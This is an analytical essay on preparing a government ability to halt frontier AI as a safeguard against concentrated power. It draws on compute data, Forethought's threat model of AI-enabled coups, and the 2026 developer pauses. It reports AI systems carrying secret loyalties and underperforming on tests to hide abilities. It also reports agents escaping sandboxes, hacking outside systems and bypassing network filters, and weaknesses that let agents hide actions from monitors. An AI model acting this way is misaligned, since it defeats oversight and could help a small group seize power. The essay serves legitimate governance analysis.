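# Preparing in advance to halt frontier AI as a safeguard against concentrated power

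## What a pause capability is and why few actors hold frontier AI

A pause capability is the combination of legal authority, technical means and trained institutions that would let governments stop frontier AI work on demand. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, including unreleased ones. A government could build a pause capability and never order a stop.

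Much of the case for building a pause capability comes from researchers who fear that developers will lose control of their systems. A different worry is illegitimate power concentration, in which a small group gains or uses great power outside lawful process and without accountability to the people it affects. A handful of companies build frontier systems, and their leaders, or a government that directs the companies, could use those systems to gain or exercise power in this way. A means of halting development, prepared in advance, would serve as a check on them. But people seeking power would also want to control it, because an official who can halt every developer can halt most of them and leave a favoured one running.

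### Training, inference and internal use

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, computers run the model on large amounts of text, images and practice problems, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the weights to narrow the gap. Inference means running the model on a question or task to produce an answer, a program or an action. The weights fit in files that a developer can copy, so a model can keep running in many places long after training ends.

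*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) defines compute as the processing power needed to train a model or run it (inference). The paper measures compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. It reports that the compute behind top models has grown by a factor of 1.5 billion in fourteen years.

Developers also run their models for their own purposes, including models that the public cannot use. This internal use is hard to observe from outside, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave some indication of its scale in the prospectus (S-1) it filed in the United States before a planned sale of shares. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to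 serve paying customers. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use, and notes that Anthropic does not disclose the split among the three.

Some of this internal use is AI research itself. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a page on which the research organisation Epoch AI tracks the industry, reports that OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their use of coding agents about every month, as valued at public prices. (Coding agents are AI systems that write and test software with little supervision; OpenAI is the developer of ChatGPT.)

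### Why few developers reach the frontier

Money is the most obvious barrier. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates of the cost of the most expensive training run to date. By July 2026, the estimate was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Epoch AI had earlier forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

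However, the cost of a single training run is a poor guide to what a newcomer would have to spend. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs for its released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and other research. A newcomer must fund that research too, or wait and learn from those who did. Spending has grown since then. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

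Future commitments are larger still, but the prospectus leaves their total blank, and published totals differ. Forlini (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute. Tom's Hardware adds up every deal named in the prospectus and gets $782–807 billion through 2036, though that sum mixes firm minimums with caps and estimates.

The chip supply chain is narrow at several points. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design most of the specialised chips used outside China, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures for all four. There are also few buyers. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue. Google gets most of its compute from chips it designs itself, and according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, it holds around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. Epoch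 AI estimates that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data do not capture every owner.

Frontier work also needs these chips in large data centres with the electricity to match. A typical site of one gigawatt costs about $38 billion up front, Epoch AI calculates. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, roughly the demand of 1.5 million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The same work estimates the capacity of five leading developers in units of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip:

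| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median estimate, H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it from cloud companies, so a government could enforce a halt through either the developer or the cloud company. Renting also makes a halt expensive. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon require minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, so a halt would reduce its income but not those payments.

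Much of the world's AI compute lies outside the five leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of it at the end of 2025 and that the five together probably used less than half. An order that applied only to them would therefore leave many chips available to others. Their lead is also short. On Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, the best open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, scores as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. Followers can also spend far less. Denain and Wu compare the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute over a year with the $141 million and $216 million spent by two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The leading developers are some months ahead and have the capacity to renew that lead, but they would lose it in a long halt that bound only them.

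### Which activity stops

"Stopping AI" can mean at least three different acts, and they fall on different people.

| Activity under the stop | What continues | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Existing models, both in public and inside the company | Slows the arrival of more capable models; the developer keeps its customers and income |
| Internal use | Public service, and training that staff carry out without the model | Slows AI research that relies on AI; the developer loses the private advantage of unreleased models |
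| Public access | Training and internal use | Users lose the model; the developer keeps it |

Someone who fears misuse by the public, such as an amateur's attempt at a biological weapon, would halt public access first. For someone who fears the developer, that could make matters worse, because only the company's own staff and whichever officials they work with would still have the model. Much of the argument over concentrated power is therefore about internal use, which is the activity outsiders see least.

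It is hard to define exactly what counts as training. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs account for 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. These estimates cover only three companies, have wide margins of error, and measure dollars rather than operations. Even so, a rule that stopped only final runs would leave most of the research budget available for experiments, and a developer could save the results to use when the halt ended.

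### Halting, pacing and being able to do either

A halt stops a defined activity completely, while pacing slows development by rule and lets it continue. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million two years later. A halt on expansion at the end of 2023 would have held it at 103,000, and a pacing rule that let capacity at most double each year would have allowed up to 412,000 by the end of 2025. Pacing restricts a developer less at any one moment, but somebody has to keep measuring for as long as the rule lasts.

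The best-known call for a halt came in March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on risks from advanced technology. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the request did not cover AI research in general or systems already on the market. The institute cited a precedent from research on recombinant DNA, which is made by splicing genetic material from different sources. Scientists had halted experiments over safety fears, and at the 1975 Asilomar conference they banned some and wrote rules under which others could proceed.

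No joint pause followed the letter. More than 30,000 people had signed it by the time the six months ran out, and the title of the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) reflects a shift from calling for a one-off pause to calling for regulation. By 2025 some researchers were asking for a standing ability to halt frontier AI.

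Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, make that request most explicitly. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and want an eventual worldwide halt that might last decades. Because they accept that the political will for one is missing, they mainly ask that humanity "preserve the option to halt" by building the technical, legal and institutional machinery in advance, which they call an "Off Switch". They argue that people who doubt that AI threatens human survival could support this too, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. The argument is sound as far as it goes, since people can agree to build the means to halt AI without agreeing on when to use it, but they would still have to agree on who would be in a position to use it.

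### Six questions to ask of any stop

In March 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the model. This is a familiar case of a public authority stopping a powerful industry, and it shows the questions any such arrangement has to settle.

1. What stops? Flights by that type of aircraft stopped. Boeing went on building it for months.
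2. Who decides? The FAA decided for the United States. Regulators elsewhere decided for themselves, some of them sooner.
3. On what trigger? The FAA acted on evidence from the crash site and from satellite tracking that the two accidents resembled each other.
4. How does anyone check compliance? Airliners carry registrations and show up on radar, so an illegal flight would be hard to hide.
5. How does work restart? Boeing changed the flight-control software, the FAA approved the changes and new pilot training, and the order ended in November 2020.
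6. Who oversees the decider? Congressional committees investigated the FAA's own part in certifying the aircraft, and courts can review its orders.

Nearly all of these questions, including what the trigger should be, are harder to answer for AI. A crash is a public event, whereas an AI halt may be meant to happen before anything has gone wrong. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore set the trigger at an amount of training compute, which regulators can count in advance, rather than at a model's results in tests for dangerous abilities, since no test covers a danger that nobody has thought of. They concede that a fixed number goes out of date and someone must keep revising it, because developers get the same ability from less compute as training methods improve.

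Checking is harder too. Al Ramiah and colleagues distinguish between setting a rule, enforcing it and verifying afterwards that people followed it. They compare these to a tax code, withholding tax from wages and an audit. A large data centre is easy to find, but its exterior doesn't show what the computers inside are doing. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, describes the company's compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Machines that serve customers could be training a new model the next day.

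The 2023 request looks thin against these six questions. Its signatories said what should stop, but left the decision to the laboratories, with governments to step in if the laboratories didn't act. They asked that the pause be "public and verifiable" without saying how anyone would verify it. They named no event that would trigger the pause, and they set its minimum length as a fixed period rather than requiring a finding that work had become safe. Barnett and Scher would instead end their halt only once the field had justified confidence that it could proceed without catastrophe, which would make whoever judges this very powerful for a very long time.

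They say little about the oversight of that judge. They acknowledge some risk that rulers could abuse the machinery to entrench authoritarian rule, but argue that careful design and enforcement by several countries can reduce it. Their own ratings suggest that much work remains. They compare four possible futures and rate their preferred one, the Off Switch followed by a halt, as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war. But they rate its risk of "bad lock-in", which includes a stable authoritarian regime, as "mid", the same as for a continuation of today's light regulation.

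## How control of frontier AI could give a small group illegitimate power

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs many other people to cooperate. Soldiers must follow orders, or at least not resist, civil servants must run the ministries, and most of the population must keep working. *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, argues that advanced AI could take over this work, which would let a handful of people, or even one, seize power with almost no human help. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who wrote the report, have in mind AI that surpasses top human experts in skills such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. At the time, they considered such AI far beyond existing systems, but noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years.

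### How coups succeed without AI

In a military coup, part of the armed forces takes power by force or the threat of it. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state removes the checks on their power one by one, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. Forethought cites a count of more than 200 successful coups by force between 1950 and 2010. Such coups are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too.

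A small part of an army can be enough to carry out a coup. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Davidson explains why, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to kill their compatriots or end up on the losing side, so each tries to work out whom the others will obey. The plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that the army is behind them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, it starts to come true. In Davidson's example, a tenth of the army could win this way even though most of the rest prefer the old government, because soldiers who dislike the new one can't safely find out how many others agree with them.

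The same logic would apply to automated forces. Davidson suggests that a plotter could succeed with the loyalty of 10% of military AI systems, as long as the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

Plotters still depend on other people after they seize power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because so much of society was unhappy with how it ruled. He argues that with sufficiently powerful AI, such a government might be able to replace the people who stopped cooperating.

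### What AI would change

Forethought identifies three risk factors, and each weakens a different check on power.

The most direct route to illegitimate power is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. Officials and soldiers can refuse an illegal order, resign or talk to a journalist. A leader who replaces them with obedient AI systems no longer faces these risks. Such a workforce can come about without anyone plotting to seize power. In one of Forethought's hypothetical examples, a military hurriedly buys robot soldiers as tension with a rival rises. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey presidential orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict.

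Ordinary citizens would lose leverage too, since a strike has little force when machines can do the work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Davidson argues that industrialisation helped democracy emerge because a well-educated, free population made a country more competitive, and that AI could reverse this. Forethought compares the likely result to the "resource curse", in which governments that get their income from natural resources become less accountable because they depend less on taxing their citizens. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies might become less accountable for the same reason.

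Secret loyalties make it harder for outsiders to inspect what they are buying, because a secretly loyal AI system would look like a normal product while serving a particular person. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them, although Forethought described the deception that developers could train into a model in 2025 as basic and easy to discover. Hiding a loyalty in a leading model also took a lot of technical work, which made it hard to do without anyone noticing. Automating AI research could remove the people who might notice. A chief executive could order the AI systems doing the research to build a loyalty into the next model, which would build it into its successor, and so on until one of these models helped to design military systems.

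The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. If everyone had similar AI, rivals could keep one another in check, but Forethought expects access to narrow because fewer companies will be able to afford frontier development and governments may merge the remaining projects. Within each project, staff may lose access to the most dangerous capabilities while chief executives and senior officials insist on keeping theirs. Forethought calculates that, if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain by 2030, a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies. Someone with sole use of those copies could have them plan election campaigns, search a constitution for loopholes, break into military networks or design new weapons.

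The three also reinforce one another. People with sole access to the best research models could hide a system's loyalty too well for any auditor to find. A secretly loyal system could in turn give the person it serves exclusive access to its full abilities by underperforming for everyone else, including in official tests.

### Who is in a position to do it

Forethought worries most about the heads of AI projects, heads of state and senior military officials. They start with different advantages.

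| Actor | Already has | Still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Head of an AI project | First access to the best models; authority over staff and compute | A way to get loyal systems into the state, or armed force of their own; secrecy throughout |
| Head of state | Legal authority; formal command of the armed forces | Control over leading models; a way past the courts and the legislature |
| Senior military officials | Troops and weapons; possibly clearance for secret hacking tools | A belief among other officers that the coup has already succeeded |

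In the interview with AXRP, Davidson compares company leaders with heads of state. Company leaders have exclusive access by default, whereas a president would have to intervene heavily in the companies to get it. But company leaders would have to keep a secret loyalty hidden for years, and somebody could discover it by inventing a better test and running it on a stored copy of an old model, or by going through the training records. A president can act openly and give a lawful-sounding reason for each step. Davidson thinks that fairly autocratic countries, such as China and Russia, face a very large risk of an executive coup because their leaders have already done at least half the work.

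The military route is a modern version of Singh's radio station. In Forethought's illustration, most of a country's military personnel rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. A few officers with clearance for advanced hacking tools break into the system and make it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support in the military.

### Concentrated power without a coup

A small group might also gain this much power without overthrowing anyone. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* gives a definition with three conditions: AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use it to "severely disempower a majority of people", and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A monopoly that a court could still break up would not meet the third condition.

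An actor might acquire power through better models, more hardware or an unusual ability to exploit AI that others also have, as a government with a large security apparatus could. On hardware, Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The resulting disempowerment of others could be political, economic or military, or it could work through control over what people know and believe. It becomes entrenched when leaders no longer need the generals, ministers or directors who could have removed them, when the population can no longer exert pressure by withholding its labour, or when AI systems keep enforcing a leader's values after the leader dies.

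Some of these routes are lawful. Stead and Hobbs include the case of a developer that makes its AI widely available but captures almost all of the economic benefit. Wider access to the models would not prevent that. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, also counts economic forces as a route, alongside seizures of power and "epistemic interference" (the erosion of people's ability to understand what is happening and coordinate against it). In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she described a United States in which elections continue and voters grow richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. A trigger for a halt would be hard to write for this case because there is no single event to act on.

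### The gap between internal and public models

Forethought estimated in 2025 that developers use a new model internally for months before releasing it to the public. This delay matters more when models are improving faster. Suppose a developer's staff always get new models four months before its customers do. If AI systems take over the research and progress becomes five times as fast, those four months will contain as much progress as twenty months did before. The delay may also grow, because developers have more reason to hold back more dangerous models.

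In an August 2026 report, the think tank IFP argues that a gap of this kind could shift power towards the leading company, which could gain great economic power or a specific advantage in hacking or persuasion. IFP calls these risks speculative, and the evidence it gathers is mixed. In one research project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. IFP also cites a simple forecast by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. It is less clear that automation has sped up progress so far. Anthropic's own measurements suggest a faster trend since its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

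Outsiders have few ways to tell how wide the gap is. According to IFP, US federal and state law require very little public disclosure about it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish safety frameworks that cover internal models, but neither law has requirements specific to automated research. Nor would either have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. A regulator who wanted to halt internal use when the gap grew too wide would therefore first need the right to measure it.

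### Remedies short of a halt

Most of Forethought's recommendations would let AI development continue but restrict what the resulting systems will do, and for whom. Developers already publish "model specs", which describe how a model should behave, and train their models to follow them. Forethought wants these documents to require AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone evade security or insert a secret loyalty. Contracts could impose similar limits on governments that buy AI.

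A model may not follow its written rules, so Forethought also proposes several technical measures. Independent teams would test whether they could get models to assist with a coup. Auditors would search for hidden objectives, with full access to the model's internals and training data, and ideally to the code. Security inside the company would have to work even against its chief executive. For example, separate teams could control different stages of development. The company could also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several secure places, so that later checks would reveal any tampering.

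The rest of the programme spreads power among more people. Developers would tell legislators, officials and auditors what their internal models can do and how they are using their compute. They would also share access to AI capabilities, more widely when the danger is lower. Strategic capabilities would go to the public where possible, and otherwise to groups that include all political parties. Hacking capabilities would go first to the people who defend critical systems. Military capabilities would stay restricted, but several government bodies would oversee them. Armed forces would buy from several suppliers, which would have to use AI from different projects so that one compromised project could not subvert all their products.

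Two of the proposals come close to a halt. Forethought suggests that contracts could give both the company and the government a veto over particularly dangerous projects or deployments, and that regulation could require approval before certain developments. It also wants autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch under human control, hard-coded so that it doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. This switch would stop weapons already in the field but not the development of new ones. It would need careful guarding, because a plotter who captured it could switch off the forces that might have resisted.

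A powerful leader might remove these safeguards. Forethought acknowledges this risk but thinks the safeguards would still help. A government can't rewrite the terms of its AI contracts alone, and other powerful people would resist losing their oversight. Many potential usurpers may also be opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. This last point is the most persuasive because it doesn't rely on anyone standing up to a determined leader.

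A halt could support this programme as well as compete with it. For instance, if auditors suspected that a model had a secret loyalty, stopping internal use would keep it from building its successor while they investigated.

### How likely it is

The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, which introduces another interview with Davidson, estimates a 10% chance of AI-enabled coups over the next 30 years. This can only be a judgement, since there are no past cases to calculate a rate from. Davidson and Hadshar raise many of the objections to their own case, so the exchange below is gentler than one with hostile critics.

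Mature democracies have rarely had coups, which is somewhat reassuring. But that record depends on soldiers refusing to take part, and the threat model begins with AI replacing those soldiers. The record is also less reassuring about executive coups. Davidson points to Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades before its leaders dismantled the checks on their power, and to Hungary, where such checks have weakened.

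Davidson himself sees large technical obstacles to a company coup. He expects a real military to use hundreds of specialised systems that interact in complicated ways, rather than one general-purpose model that controls every drone and vehicle. A plotter's AI would have to design all of these systems to remain under the plotter's control. Military contractors might notice flaws in the designs, and armed forces already look for foreign sabotage. He concludes that nobody may be able to tell in advance whether such a plan would work, which could deter people from trying it. This weakens the concern about company leaders more than the concern about heads of state, who could demand loyalty openly.

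Fear of the AI itself might also hold a plotter back. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, argues that a company able to create a secretly loyal AI should worry that the AI has secret goals of its own. Even a one-in-twenty chance of this might deter an executive who already has a comfortable life. Davidson replies that a company willing to release the model has already accepted that risk, and that training the model to be loyal needn't increase it. But he concedes that a plotter would probably have to push the AI into the armed forces faster than rivals did, and that an executive who feared losing control of it would hesitate to do that.

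Existing institutions may also cope. Hadshar allows that voters, courts, the media and today's powerful people will fight to keep their influence, and that ordinary regulation might be enough. But she told Qureshi in an interview that she doubts whether checks that evolved over centuries at human speed will still work at the speed of AI. She also accepts that AI may never become powerful enough to give a small group this kind of power, or that automated research may speed up AI progress only slightly. The evidence on acceleration is mixed, so a slight speed-up remains possible.

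Hadshar's last objection is that prevention could backfire. Government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but may make it easier for officials to do so. IFP has a similar concern, and one of its tests for new policies is that they should not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse. This objection clearly applies to a pause capability.

### Where a stop would interrupt one pathway

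Forethought describes in general terms how a company head could use a secret loyalty in AI models to seize power. First, the company builds a model that can do AI research. Its head replaces the human researchers with copies of the model that answer to nobody else, and orders them to hide a loyalty to the company head in the next generation. The new models pass outside inspection, and government agencies and the armed forces adopt them or use them to design military systems. Once there are enough of these systems, the company head orders some to seize power and others to stand aside.

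The table shows what each kind of stop would do if it took effect at the start of a given stage. "Access" here includes access by government customers.

| Stage | Stop to training | Stop to internal use | Stop to access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company builds a model that can do AI research | Prevents the stage | Slows it, if earlier models are helping | No direct effect |
| Model replaces human researchers | No effect, because the model already exists | Prevents the stage | No effect |
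| AI researchers hide a loyalty in the next model | Prevents the stage, if the order covers small adjustments | Forces the company head to rely on human staff | No effect |
| State agencies and armed forces adopt the new models | No effect | Little effect | Prevents the stage, if the order covers the state |
| Systems act on the order to seize power | No effect | No effect | Works only if someone can switch off systems already in use |

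A halt to training works best before the research model exists. After that, its effect depends on how the order defines training. Developers often adjust finished models with short additional training, known as fine-tuning. Forethought warns that any fine-tuning could produce a model that acts against its original rules. Fine-tuning requires far less compute than building a model from scratch, so a halt that applied only above a high compute threshold would probably miss it.

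An order against internal use would interrupt the middle of the sequence, where the plan depends on having no witnesses. Human researchers would have to return to their jobs. The plot would still be possible, but the company head would again need some of them to build the loyalty or knowingly ignore it. The order would have to cover the company's leadership and any officials who work there, with an exception for auditors, who may have to run the model to examine it.

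Access to frontier AI becomes decisive when the state starts to buy it. The danger then comes from the copies in ministries and armed forces, and an order that withdrew the model only from the public would leave that danger in place. Once those copies are deployed, only something like Forethought's off-switch for weapons would help, and only if the people who controlled the switch had not joined the plot to seize power.

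Someone with exclusive access to a very capable model might also use it to hack military networks or plan a political campaign, without training anything new or selling the model to anyone. Of the three possible stops, to training, sales and internal use, only the last would interrupt this.

### What a stop leaves in place

If one company is ahead when a freeze on training begins, it keeps its best model while its rivals are barred from training a better one to catch up. It could also use its idle training capacity to run more copies of that model. If someone had already hidden a loyalty in the model, the freeze would prevent the developer from training it out, unless there were an exception for repairs.

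Halting public access leaves insiders with the model. If the halt lasted long enough for internal work to advance, it would also widen the gap that IFP describes.

Stopping internal use avoids both problems and is the most valuable of the three under this threat model. It is also the hardest to check, partly because the person with the most reason to break the order controls the records.

The ability to halt AI is no safeguard if the person trying to seize power controls it. In an executive coup, a head of state gains power by acting through lawful offices, and they could easily use the authority to halt AI in this way. Forethought lists lobbying for restrictions on competitors as one way a leading project could extend its lead, and a friendly official with the power to halt development could help the project much more. The risk grows if restraint leaves only one project operating. A US export-control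 order took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, so the power to remove one developer's models already exists.

The obvious response is to divide control of the switch among several people. Forethought proposes something similar for autonomous weapons, where large groups of machines would act only after several people had approved the order. But if several officials must all agree before AI development stops, a usurper needs only one ally among them to keep it going. Requiring their agreement to continue development would instead let any one of them shut down a rival, or threaten to do so to extract a favour.

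## When companies stopped themselves in 2026

Apart from the export-control order in June, the stops to frontier AI work in 2026 came from the developers themselves, without an order from any official. OpenAI twice paused parts of its training and internal use, and held back a new model. Anthropic paused some of its training and later postponed work on its next model.

Most of the stops came after AI agents got out of the closed environments, or sandboxes, where developers train and test them. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents through a misconfigured third-party test environment.

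Much of the work that stopped was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error to earn rewards. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies traced part of the problem to this training, because a model can learn to earn rewards by cheating or doing harm.

| Stop | What stopped | What continued | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run; many uses of the unreleased model Astra | Public service; smaller training runs | Two weeks for models meant for release; until 28 August for the largest run | New security and monitoring requirements |
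| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments; some hacking tests | Other reinforcement learning; releases | Several weeks, longer for some environments | Manual review or better monitoring |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Public service | 11 days | A repaired network filter and further security tests |
| OpenAI, from 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal use, apart from the September pause | Open-ended | The company's own safety standard |
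| Anthropic, from 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | Existing models | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

### OpenAI's pauses

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped the riskiest work immediately. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided workload by workload what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company announced this on 18 August, apparently after the pause had ended, and did not answer questions about when it began, Shepparton News reports.

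A separate discovery prolonged the slowdown. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still waiting when the company published *Path to Astra* (2026) four days later.

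On 20 September, another agent bypassed its internet restrictions, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), a news report that quotes OpenAI's account. The model had to find information about a person from biographical clues, using a search tool limited to stored web pages. When the tool returned irrelevant results, the model found a gap in the network filter and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI permanently stopped that training run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further.

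OpenAI ended that pause on 1 October, 11 days after it began, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The 11 days seem to run from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the affected run, so the wider pause was probably shorter. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and the company fixed the flaws they had used. It also barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October.

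During this pause, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but the company had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The decision applied only to the release, so once internal use of frontier models resumed, OpenAI's staff may have been using a model that nobody outside the company could get.

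OpenAI had also limited access to the original Astra, which was to go first to a small group including the US government and companies that OpenAI declined to name (Fortune, 2026). Limiting access keeps Astra's hacking abilities from criminals but also creates the kind of exclusive access that worries Forethought.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. The company stopped outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and briefly stopped its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks. OODA Loop reports that most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, when Anthropic described the pause, but that some high-risk environments still needed manual review or updated monitoring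 tools. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

The later delay differed because it came at the start of building a new model. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model. The essay, quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, also called for more government regulation. Amodei described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that it could build AI safely.

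### Why a voluntary stop is weak evidence

Of these cases, OpenAI's September pause comes closest to what a government would need, because it covered internal use. It suggests that a leading developer can switch off tool use by its best models for several days without wrecking its business.

OpenAI's pause doesn't show that a government could get the same result by ordering one. OpenAI chose the trigger, decided which work to pause and judged when that work could resume. Its descriptions of the scope also vary. A spokesperson told Fortune that "everything was paused after Hugging Face", but OpenAI wrote that the summer pause "did not halt all research". Someone enforcing a government order would need to know which description was accurate.

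Outsiders had few ways to find out. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

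A developer seeking power would be even harder to deal with. A chief executive who was building a secret loyalty into a model could announce a pause, exempt that project, and still be praised for pausing.

A company that wanted to stop everything might also struggle to do it. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, has said there is no public record of any company rehearsing a full shutdown. A rehearsal would show how long it takes to stop every training run and every running copy of a model, and whether staff know who can give the order. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports in its headline that OpenAI's "kill switch failed" in the September incident.

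OpenAI has a procedure for stopping individual activities. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. Fortune describes this pause as automatic, but OpenAI says staff make the pause. The difference matters because a chief executive who wanted the activity to continue could tell staff to wait.

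### The promises behind the stops

OpenAI slowed Astra under a framework that it wrote, interprets and can change. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards good enough for release. The government's part was small. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the model.

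Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to apply as its models become more capable. It used to include a commitment to pause training if Anthropic could not make a model safe enough. Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, published in February 2026. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

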